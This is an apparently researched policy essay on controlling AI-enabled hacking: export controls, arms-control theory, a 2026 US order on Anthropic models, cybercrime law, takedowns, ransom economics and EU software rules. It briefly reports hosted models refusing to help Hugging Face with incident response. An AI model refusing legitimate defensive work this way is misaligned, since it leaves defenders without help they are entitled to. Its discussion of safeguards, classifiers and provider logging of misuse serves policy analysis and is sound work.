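- 128-bit keys: 2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38

In 1995 a French student found a 40-bit key in about eight days by trying possible keys on some 120 workstations and a few larger machines. The export version, which used 40-bit keys, therefore gave almost no protection against anyone with access to a university's computers. Trying the same share of 128-bit keys at the same speed would take about 7 × 10^24 years.

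US export controls on encryption came under pressure from programmers, foreign products and the courts. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Supporters also printed the program's source code as a book, which the rules let them export. By 1999, developers in about 35 other countries offered some 800 encryption products. That year, a federal appeals panel ruled that the restrictions on source code violated the right to free speech. The court agreed to rehear the case, but the government loosened most of the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing.

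The restrictions probably delayed the use of strong encryption in ordinary products by several years, as the intelligence agencies wanted. They also left foreign customers with weak security and cost American companies sales. The harm outlasted the policy. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still supported the old export-grade encryption, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using it, which put Americans at risk too.

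The American export restrictions on encryption are the best historical case for the replication argument, but hacking models differ from encryption in two ways. Foreign encryption was as strong as American encryption, so the restrictions kept little from a determined buyer, whereas the best open-weight models are still months behind the best hosted ones at hacking. Strong encryption also mainly protects the person who uses it, so its spread made most people safer. The spread of exploit-building helps defenders too, but it much more directly harms everyone who hasn't updated their software.

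### Intrusion software and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The second attempt was international, through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods whose export each should control. It includes the United States, Russia and most of Europe, but not China, which proposed its own controls on AI hacking tools in October 2026. The lists aren't binding, and each country writes and enforces its own rules.

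In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement added items related to "intrusion software" to its control list, after journalists and activists had found European spyware in the hands of repressive governments. The new items covered the systems for creating, delivering and controlling intrusion software, along with the technology for developing it. The drafters left out the software itself so that people would not break export law by carrying an infected phone across a border.

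Researchers objected mainly to the word "technology". To explain a flaw properly, a researcher often has to show how to exploit it, and that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. An American might need an export license before reporting a flaw to a German software company. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, it received hundreds of mostly hostile comments and dropped the draft. HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan that year because of the legal uncertainty.

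The United States then asked the other members to renegotiate, and in December 2017 they exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the controls on technology. In October 2021, the Commerce Department published a new rule that added a purpose test to a control that had started eight years earlier as a list. Companies can send most of the listed tools to most countries without a license, unless they know or have reason to know that someone will use the tools on a system without its owner's permission. Some government customers face stricter conditions.

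The controls did give governments some power over spyware companies. In 2016, Italy revoked Hacking Team's general export permission, so the company had to apply for a license for each sale outside the European Union. But a license requirement stops a sale only if the government refuses the license, and governments often approve of sales to their allies. Companies could also move to countries with looser rules.

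Much of the burden of export controls fell on defenders, especially independent researchers who couldn't afford a lawyer. A license can also come too late to be useful. In October 2026, American agencies had three days to fix PHP flaws that attackers were already exploiting, so even a two-week wait for permission to share details would have been far too long.

The 2013 Wassenaar controls on intrusion software did not exempt incident response. Anthropic avoided that mistake by listing incident response as a benign use, but hosted models still refused to help Hugging Face. Exemptions are harder to apply with a filter than at customs, where an officer applying the Wassenaar exemptions can check the exporter's name, customer and paperwork.

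### When rival governments can agree

Export controls need only the cooperation of like-minded governments. A treaty limiting cyber-capable models would have to include rivals, and each would want proof that the others were complying. In 2023, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued that a treaty between rivals is possible only if inspections reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing so much that they endanger the inspected country. Two features of a technology determine how difficult this is.

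One is how easily an outsider can distinguish its military from its civilian uses. When the two look alike, governments need closer inspections. The other is how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors who examine something that a country uses everywhere will learn a lot about matters the treaty doesn't cover. Vaynman and Volpe applied this to 24 technologies, some of them in more than one period, which made 29 cases:

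| | Few uses | Embedded in many activities |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles after 1970: treaties limited them | Warships: the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 relied on each side's own intelligence |
| Military use hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, and space technology after 1970: almost no agreements |

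Their most convincing evidence comes from technologies that changed category while the rivals stayed the same. Early satellites had few uses and were easy to identify, and in 1967 the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies and businesses relied on satellites for many purposes. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the US Space Shuttle, but the Americans considered it civilian and couldn't find an acceptable way to prove that.

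Missiles, by contrast, became easier to limit. A proposed freeze failed in 1964, when the same rockets and launch sites served both spaceflight and nuclear war. Once military missiles were in underground silos, the United States and the Soviet Union could count them from above, and they signed limits in the 1970s. Better satellites and a more even balance of forces also helped, so the change in the rockets probably doesn't fully explain the agreements. The number of cases is also small, with only two in the easiest category, and the researchers who judge how "embedded" a technology is already know how the talks ended.

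The Biological Weapons Convention, the one agreement in the worst category, still supports the theory. It bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons program after signing it.

Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, reached a similar conclusion about hacking in particular. The two researchers, then at the US Army's Cyber Institute, identified four obstacles:

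1. Governments can't measure each other's strength. They can count warheads, but nobody can count or reliably destroy programs that people can copy, and many hacking tools work only against one particular target.
2. They can't predict the military effect of new techniques, which appear with little warning, so a treaty might be out of date before anyone signed it.
3. They can't check compliance. Malicious software can be written almost anywhere, so inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks, where they would also learn how to attack them. Spying on the networks instead would look like preparation for an attack.
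4. They can't easily punish cheating. The victim has to establish who did it, persuade the other parties, and find a proportionate response, perhaps long after the event.

### How well the theories fit AI models

Cyber-capable models seem to belong in Vaynman and Volpe's worst category, where the two researchers expected military AI to end up. The same weights can fix a flaw or exploit it, and Moonshot's filtering removed little of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. Programmers, banks, hospitals and armed forces all use these models, so a foreign inspector who could examine how a country used them would learn a great deal about that country.

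The chemical industry supplies most of the economy and still accepts inspectors, so wide civilian use doesn't always make inspection impossible. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the narrow role of chemical weapons within armies. An inspector at a chemical plant may learn trade secrets but not how the country would fight a war. A country wouldn't have that assurance if inspectors visited an AI data center that also served its military.

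The first of Borghard and Lonergan's obstacles has shrunk somewhat, because a model is a more general weapon than a single exploit and testers can score it. The American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 together, but they could do so only because Moonshot intended to publish it. A government could keep a much stronger model secret, and the rules for testing would have to allow for scaffolding added later. The second obstacle has grown, because the open-weight record on ExploitBench rose from 32% with Kimi K3 to 54% with GLM-5.3 in about a month.

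Both theories are about governments limiting each other's arsenals, though, and much of the harm from hacking comes from criminals. Two rivals could agree to make hosting companies check their customers, and neither would have to open its military networks to inspection or give up its own hacking. Some governments tolerate criminals who attack only foreigners, so such an agreement could still fail, but for lack of political will rather than because verification was impossible.

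Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments facing a technology of this kind should restrict behavior instead of capabilities, even though they can then respond only after the damage is done. Helene Pleil and colleagues reached much the same view after reviewing the literature and interviewing experts. Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach* describes their proposal to define and punish certain uses of cyber tools instead of trying to control the tools.

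### The American order of June 2026

The US government put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The Commerce Department had often sent private letters like this to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese customers. This letter covered foreigners everywhere, a breadth that Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls unprecedented.

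The order was also legally new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that an earlier rule, which the administration had chosen not to enforce, covered only model weights. This order treated the model itself as controlled technology and its use over the internet as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote use of software is not an export if the customer never receives the software. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none.

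An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog found it odd that the department had restricted people from every country under a regulation about military intelligence in a defined set of countries. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Members of Congress from both parties asked what the legal authority was and what the criteria were for restoring access (Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). The government might still have won in court, because judges give it considerable leeway on national security (Forecast International, *Echoes of Export Control Past*, 2026).

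R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Inspectors can check a machine's serial number, but a hosted model's user may have given only an email address, can disguise their location, and can pass the answers to anyone. The argument is right about nationality, which Anthropic couldn't check, but it overstates the lack of a chokepoint. Anthropic's servers were a very effective one, since the company cut off every user in the world within hours.

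The government's next step was closer to vetted access. On June 26 it allowed selected American organizations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Mayer Brown notes that another developer said the same day that, at the government's request, it was releasing its newest models first to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. The rest of the controls ended on June 30. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, and to tell officials about serious jailbreaks.

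There is no public evidence that the order prevented an attack. It led to a stricter classifier and closer testing, but Anthropic might have agreed to both without it. In the meantime, defenders lost access too, and security leaders asked the government to lift the controls for that reason, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. R Street also warns that foreign customers now have a reason to avoid American models. An obvious alternative is an open-weight Chinese model such as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published four days after the order.

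American export rules also largely exempt software its developer has already published. The rules can therefore cover a hosted model with safeguards more easily than an open-weight model with almost none. Khawam (2026) thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints (*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

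In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export control bureau issued a rule that aims to stop companies from getting around chip controls by renting the chips in other countries (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centers will need a license for advanced chips if they provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Like other checks on large buyers of computing power, the rule could slow the next Chinese open-weight model but not attacks that use existing ones.

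Further limits on models remain possible. In July, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the temporary restrictions were a step toward objective standards for reviewing frontier models (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). If such standards were published, developers would at least know in advance what could trigger an order, but the problem of foreign supply would remain.

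### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France have tried to control the market for hacking tools without restricting the code. In February 2024 they brought governments, companies and researchers together in London to discuss "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", meaning the spyware, exploits and hacking services that companies sell. The founding declaration, *The Pall Mall Process* (UK government, 2024), accepts that people can develop and use such tools legitimately. It addresses the spread and irresponsible use of the tools, so it avoids the question of which software to list, which caused so much trouble at Wassenaar.

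In April 2025 the participants agreed on a voluntary code of practice for how states regulate, buy and use hacking tools. More than 20 states have since endorsed it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Next Phase of Pall Mall Process Begins* identifies large gaps in the code, which doesn't prohibit governments from buying high-risk spyware or require them to tell the company that could fix an unknown flaw when they buy or exploit it. The center also worries that the code's references to controls on researchers could lead to restrictive licensing, much as in 2015.

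In December 2025 the process turned to the industry, inviting vulnerability researchers and exploit developers to a private consultation on good practice, with guidelines to follow in 2026, according to techUK (2025). The worst companies, such as those that sell spyware to dictators, are harder to reach because they have little reason to answer a consultation. Kat Sommer, in RUSI's *Paris, Pall Mall and a Code of Practice for Cyber Capabilities*, named the "unengaged" minority of the industry as one of the two main challenges.

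Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* found little evidence that any country had changed its behavior after endorsing the code. Spyware companies or their infrastructure were still present in seven of the countries that endorsed it, including the United States, France and Germany. The Accord is an alliance of technology companies, whose products spyware makers attack, but its conclusion isn't surprising, because the code is voluntary and recent and some of the governments that endorsed it buy from spyware companies. The code for companies, which the Accord considers equally important, was still to come when it published the study.

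A code of conduct for sellers could apply to a company that rents out an open-weight model for hacking, whichever model it uses and however often it changes models. But the code only works if the seller has a reputation or a government contract to lose. It wouldn't cover someone who downloads GLM-5.3 and runs it privately, because no seller is involved.

### What leaky controls can still achieve

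Defenders of arms control reply that pessimists set the standard too high. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. Several of the nine got around the controls, and alliances and high costs also kept the number down, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave governments a way to reassure their neighbors and made secret programs harder to run. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq abandoned a joint missile project, Condor II, after Western countries restricted the technology and put pressure on them, though North Korea went ahead with its own missiles despite the controls.

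Verification can also improve. In 1949, American aircraft carrying radiation sensors detected the first Soviet nuclear test, and governments later built agreements around what such sensors could detect. The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* uses this history to argue that cyber agreements may look impossible only until someone combines new technology with new ideas. The analogy fits training a model better than running one, because training a leading model requires a large data center with a great deal of power, while running a model leaves nothing like fallout to detect from a distance.

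A control that doesn't stop everyone can still be worthwhile if the time it gains has lasting benefits. The encryption rules gained the intelligence agencies several years but had no lasting benefit. Delaying the spread of a hacking model can lead to safer software, but only if the control doesn't also hold up the people fixing that software, as the June order did.

Rules about conduct appear to have worked between states at least once. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. Neither gave up any hacking tools, and both remained free to spy for other reasons. Security companies and officials saw less commercial espionage over the following year, China-US Focus reports, although some of the decline may have started before the agreement. Each government knew what the other objected to, could often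 trace an intrusion to its source, and had trade worth protecting. A criminal gang with a downloaded model has much less to lose, and governments can't negotiate such an agreement with it.

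## Controlling attacks instead of tools

Governments can't negotiate with a criminal gang, but they can arrest its members, seize its servers, cut off its income and make its victims harder to attack. These end-use controls work whatever tool the gang used. Uren recommends this approach, arguing that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Uren wants them to put less effort into guardrails and export bans, and more into securing public and private systems.

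Critics of safeguards say that blocked attackers switch to another tool and that any delay is short. The same objections apply to controlling attacks, because criminals can replace a seized server.

### What criminal law says about hacking tools

The main treaty on computer crime is the Convention on Cybercrime, which countries began signing in Budapest in 2001. Its members must outlaw breaking into computer systems, sabotaging them and intercepting private data. The Council of Europe, which drew up the treaty, says the wording is technology-neutral so that it can cover future methods. Someone who breaks into a company with an AI agent therefore commits the same offense as someone who types every command.

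Article 6 of the treaty deals with the tools. It covers people who make, sell, obtain, distribute or possess a hacking program, if:

- the developer designed or adapted the program primarily for committing such offenses
- the person intends that someone will use it for one
- the purpose isn't authorized testing or protection of a system

The drafters argued at length about the word "primarily". Prosecutors could rarely have proved a case if the article had covered only programs with no lawful use, and guilt would have depended entirely on the owner's intent if it had covered every program. "Primarily" was the compromise, and it usually leaves out dual-use tools. Countries can opt out of most of Article 6, but they must still outlaw selling or distributing passwords for use in these crimes.

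Germany's version, section 202c of its criminal code, took effect in 2007 and alarmed security professionals. It criminalized preparing certain hacking offenses by making or spreading programs whose "purpose" was to commit them. The head of a penetration-testing company, a professor who taught students to use scanning tools, and a Linux user complained to the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG).

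The court declined to take up the complaints in its decision *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), because the law didn't apply to what the complainants were doing. A program falls under section 202c only if someone wrote or modified it to commit such offenses. That intention also has to show outwardly, for example in the program's design or in advertising aimed at illegal use. Being suitable for crime, or even especially suitable, isn't enough. The penetration testers also used real malware from dubious internet forums, and this malware probably met the definition. They could still lawfully obtain it, because they tested systems with the owners' consent and so weren't preparing a crime.

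By this standard, publishing GLM-5.3 would probably be legal, since Z.ai built it for programming and for finding flaws that people can fix. Someone who retrained it to attack companies and advertised it on a criminal forum would have a much weaker legal defense. Such laws can therefore cover people who sell malicious chatbots, but not the general-purpose models that supply most of the ability.

Section 202c also burdened defenders. The Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, told the court that the law had created great uncertainty among companies and researchers but hardly limited criminals, who could get their programs from abroad. The court's decision should have settled much of this uncertainty, but a draft text for a parliamentary commission, published by the Bundestag (2013), still mentioned uncertainty about the hacking offenses at security companies and universities.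 Intent is a fairer test than what a program can do, though researchers have to trust prosecutors to read their intentions correctly.

### How long takedowns last

The best measurements concern booters, which are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. Such an attack floods a site or a home connection with traffic until it stops working, and a subscription starts at a few dollars a month. Researchers can count many of these attacks with decoy machines, so they can see what happens after the police act. A study by Ben Collier and colleagues, *Booting the booters* (2019), used five years of such data. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, examined a larger international operation that began in December 2022 and summarized earlier work. Together they give these results:

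| Action | Effect on attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Highly publicized court cases | No consistent effect | – |
| A hacking forum closes its booter market, 2016 | Significant fall | 13 weeks |
| Police adverts warn British users, 2017–18 | Attacks on UK targets stop growing while others rise | About six months, until the adverts ended |
| The FBI seizes 15 sites, December 2018 | Down by a third | At least 10 weeks |
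| Police seize 49 sites, December 2022 | Down by 20–40% | At most about six weeks |
| Police seize 13 more, May 2023 | No clear effect | – |

A one-third fall in attacks lasting ten weeks prevents about 3.3 weeks' worth of normal attacks. A 20–40% fall lasting six weeks prevents 1.2 to 2.4 weeks' worth, though this second estimate may be too high because attacks often drop around Christmas anyway. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) measured traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers after the 2018 operation and also found only a temporary reduction. One booter quickly resumed business at a new address.

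The 2022 operation took down half of all active booters. Of the 48 seized, 23 never came back. The other 25 returned, typically within a day, but had lost 80–90% of their visitors. Attack numbers still recovered as new small booters opened. Vu and colleagues also found that users were more afraid of arrest and that some operators had left the business, so the operation may have had effects not reflected in the attack counts.

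The adverts were the best value, since they cost only a few thousand pounds. Many booter customers are teenagers who wrongly believe the service is legal. A warning can correct that belief, but it would do little to discourage a professional extortionist.

The evidence on Operation Endgame is weaker because nobody can count ransomware attacks as precisely. In its first round, in May 2024, police arrested four people and took down more than 100 servers (Fortune, 2024). The May 2025 round took down about 300 servers (Riehle, *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware*, 2025). In June 2026 the authorities disabled 326 servers and 142 domains and recovered 27 million sets of stolen data (Eurojust, *Operation Endgame continues*, 2026). These numbers measure police activity rather than ransomware attacks, and a gang can rent new servers.

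The time it took the malware to reappear is more informative. Uren reports that SystemBC was back within three months of its takedown, Bumblebee within five and DanaBot within six. Customers can also move to a competitor. Proofpoint found that the first Endgame takedowns had prepared the market for Rhadamanthys, a program that steals passwords. After police took Rhadamanthys down in November 2025, most of its users seemed to be leaving for rivals such as Vidar, according to SpyCloud's *Analyzing the Impact of the Operation Endgame Takedown on Rhadamanthys*.

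Seized malware services have come back after roughly three to six months, about as long as open-weight models take to catch up with hosted ones. If safeguards are dismissed because their effect is temporary, takedowns should be dismissed for the same reason. The evidence for takedowns is better in one respect, because researchers have counted a fall in booter attacks. The delay before open-weight models catch up shows only when attackers could get an ability, not how many attacks the wait prevented.

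Uren argues that policing cybercrime, like mowing a lawn, has to go on indefinitely. Endgame, for example, hit Bumblebee and Trickbot a second time in 2025. Repeating an operation doesn't guarantee results, as the second booter operation showed, but each round forces criminals to rebuild and gives them another reason to distrust their suppliers.

### Sanctions and ransom payments

Sanctions on a ransomware gang make it illegal for many victims to pay, which should cut the gang's income. They work only if the victim knows who is asking for the money. After the United States sanctioned the Russian gang Evil Corp in 2019, the gang kept renaming its ransomware, and the security company Mandiant later linked the gang to attacks that used LockBit, another group's ransomware. Recorded Future (2026) found that high-risk hosting networks, which rent servers to criminals, also kept operating in 2025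 by rapidly rebranding, despite sanctions and police pressure.

Figures on ransom payments look more encouraging at first. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, estimates that 28% of victims paid in 2025, and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* puts the share in 2022 at 78.9%. Coveware, which helps victims respond to extortion, said 23% paid in the third quarter of 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports a new low for the second quarter of 2026. Among clients who had lost data but could still use their systems, 15% paid.

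Sophos (2026) found no such decline. Among victims whose data had been encrypted, 48% paid, close to the average for the previous four years. Both results can be true if the change is mostly in the kind of attack. Victims with encrypted files pay to get their systems working again, while victims of data theft pay for a promise to delete the data, which more of them now doubt.

Police work probably added to that doubt. When an international operation broke into LockBit's systems in February 2024, investigators found that the gang had kept data it had promised to delete. Coveware says many advisers had until then recommended paying because they assumed LockBit would protect its reputation. So a takedown can have a lasting effect if it reveals something that victims remember, even when the gang finds new servers.

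Total payments have barely moved, however. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* compares $820 million in 2025 with a year earlier. But The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* explains that Chainalysis raises its estimates as it identifies more payments. It first put 2024 at $813 million and later at $892 million, and it expects 2025 to reach about $900 million. Both comparisons of like with like give a rise of about 1%:

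- first estimates: $813 million to $820 million
- later estimates: $892 million to about $900 million

The 8% decline comes from comparing a late estimate for 2024 with an early one for 2025. Fewer victims are paying, but there are more victims and some pay much more. The average payment in Coveware's data nearly tripled in one quarter to $1.88 million because a few victims, notably law firms, paid very large sums, while the median halved to $150,000. All these figures predate Black October.

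Income still looks like a better target than the price of tools. An extortionist's expected profit from one break-in is roughly:

- profit = (chance that the victim pays × payment) − cost of the break-in − (chance of punishment × cost of punishment)

If 15% of victims pay $150,000 each, an attacker can expect an income of $22,500 per victim. The autumn campaign with AI agents cost about $50 per successful break-in. Criminals can also buy ready-made access to a company's network, which cost about $671 on average in 2025, according to a Chainalysis figure that SANS reports. Forcing an attacker to pay $671 instead of $50 would reduce the profit by less than 3%, while persuading a third of the paying victims to refuse would reduce it by about a third. This is an argument against safeguards that only make hacking more expensive, but it doesn't apply to attacks that the criminal couldn't carry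 out at all without a stronger model.

### Making the target harder to attack, and who pays

Safer software protects its users even from attackers the police can't reach. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is the most ambitious attempt to require it. The Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, and takes effect in stages.

Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. Severe security incidents have similar deadlines. From December 11, 2027, manufacturers must also sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and provide free security updates, normally for at least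 five years. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The reporting duty starts only after an attack has begun. In October 2026, attackers began trying to exploit the PHP flaws within hours, so a warning after 24 hours could have come too late for the first victims, though it could still have helped later ones. The duties that start in 2027 will probably do more, because secure defaults and long support periods reduce exploitable weaknesses before anyone attacks.

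Victims now bear most of the cost. Sophos puts the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack at $1.7 million. Small organizations are also worse at stopping attacks early. In the same study, 34% of organizations with 100 to 250 employees stopped an attack before encryption or extortion, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000. The Act shifts some of the cost to manufacturers, who will presumably pass part of it on in higher prices. The shift is reasonable because a customer such as a dental practice can't fix a flaw in a product it buys, while the manufacturer can fix it for every customer.

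Volunteers who write open-source software without making money from it are largely exempt. A legal duty would probably make many of them give up, but the exemption leaves the slowest repairs to the people with the least money. Companies that build products from open-source parts must check those parts and report any flaws they find to the maintainers, along with any fix they have written. If companies take this duty seriously, some of the industry's money will go toward fixing the volunteers' code.

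A new EU liability directive treats software as a product for which the maker can owe compensation, and member countries have to apply it to products sold after December 8, 2026. Individuals can claim for injury, damaged property or lost private data. Companies can't use it to recover what they lose when their business stops, so it puts limited pressure on the makers of business software.

Better code also doesn't stop an attacker whom an employee lets in. Coveware found that attackers in the second quarter of 2026 mostly used stolen passwords, fake help-desk calls and similar deception, and used software flaws less than before. Members of one group walked into law offices, pretended to be IT staff and copied files from the computers. Companies can make stolen passwords and fake calls less effective with stricter rules for resetting passwords and login keys that a fake website can't capture.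 These measures cost money and annoy staff, but they don't require a new model or law.

### Safe havens and slow investigations

Punishment deters only people who risk being punished. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) describes Russia as a refuge for some criminals but not others. After Endgame began, Russian authorities raided money-laundering services such as Cryptex, which were causing political trouble and had little intelligence value. But Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against four members of the Trickbot gang whom Germany had added to Europe's most-wanted list. Leaked chats suggest that senior members of the gang had ties to Russian intelligence. Such chats can contain boasts and lies, but the lack of arrests doesn't depend on them. For a gang with this kind of protection, the last term in the profit formula is close to zero.

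Investigators often can't tell who the attacker is. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes criminals who route their traffic through hijacked home devices and rent servers through chains of companies in several countries. Police may have to send another legal request abroad for each company in the chain. Europol calls the result a "velocity gap" between the police and criminals, who work faster with AI.

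Cheap and fast attacks widen that gap. The agents in the autumn campaign typically needed 23 hours for a successful break-in, which is faster than any court works. An arrest a year later may prevent the attacker's next crimes, but it can't undo a week of disruption at a hospital or make stolen records secret again. Safeguards and better software have an advantage because they act before the harm.

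### Why the two kinds of control work better together

The police often depend on records that a company kept for its own reasons. Vu and colleagues mention a booter operator who was arrested in 2018 after investigators connected his account at Cloudflare, an internet security company, to his Google account. ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting* reports that Europol traced customers of the SmokeLoader botnet, a network of hijacked computers, through a database seized in Operation Endgame.

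The provider of a hosted model holds similar records. These records can show what an attacker asked for, which companies were targeted and when each step happened, and the attacker can't delete them. In the 2025 spying campaign, Anthropic used its records to notify the organizations under attack. With a downloaded model, investigators have to find the attacker's machines before they can get such records. Sometimes they are lucky, as when the hacker of the 14 companies edited a résumé on the stolen server used for the attacks, which gave researchers the hacker's full name and location.

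This is a good reason to keep watching hosted models even where similar open-weight models exist. Unlike a filter, a log stays useful there as long as some attackers keep using the service. It may not identify them, since they can use stolen access keys, and it only helps the police if it still exists when they ask for it. Europol complains that data is often gone by then. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 requests for 30 days, which is short for an investigation across several countries. Keeping everything for years would risk exposing defenders' lists of unfixed flaws, so it would be better to keep long-term records only for accounts that the provider has flagged for serious misuse.

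Policing can also make safeguards more effective. The police could keep many amateurs from switching to unguarded models by closing the services that rent them out. In the earlier example, safeguards remove 52% of the uplift if 60% of blocked attackers switch, but 84% if only 20% do. The booter studies suggest that each closure might work for only weeks or months, so the police would have to keep closing services.

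Models can also help police forces and the companies that assist them. Criminals could use the 27 million sets of stolen data from June for further crimes, so somebody has to sort the data and warn the owners. A model could do much of that work quickly, provided it doesn't refuse to handle stolen passwords. The police and these companies therefore need vetted access to a hosted model, or a capable open-weight one on their own machines, before the next seizure.
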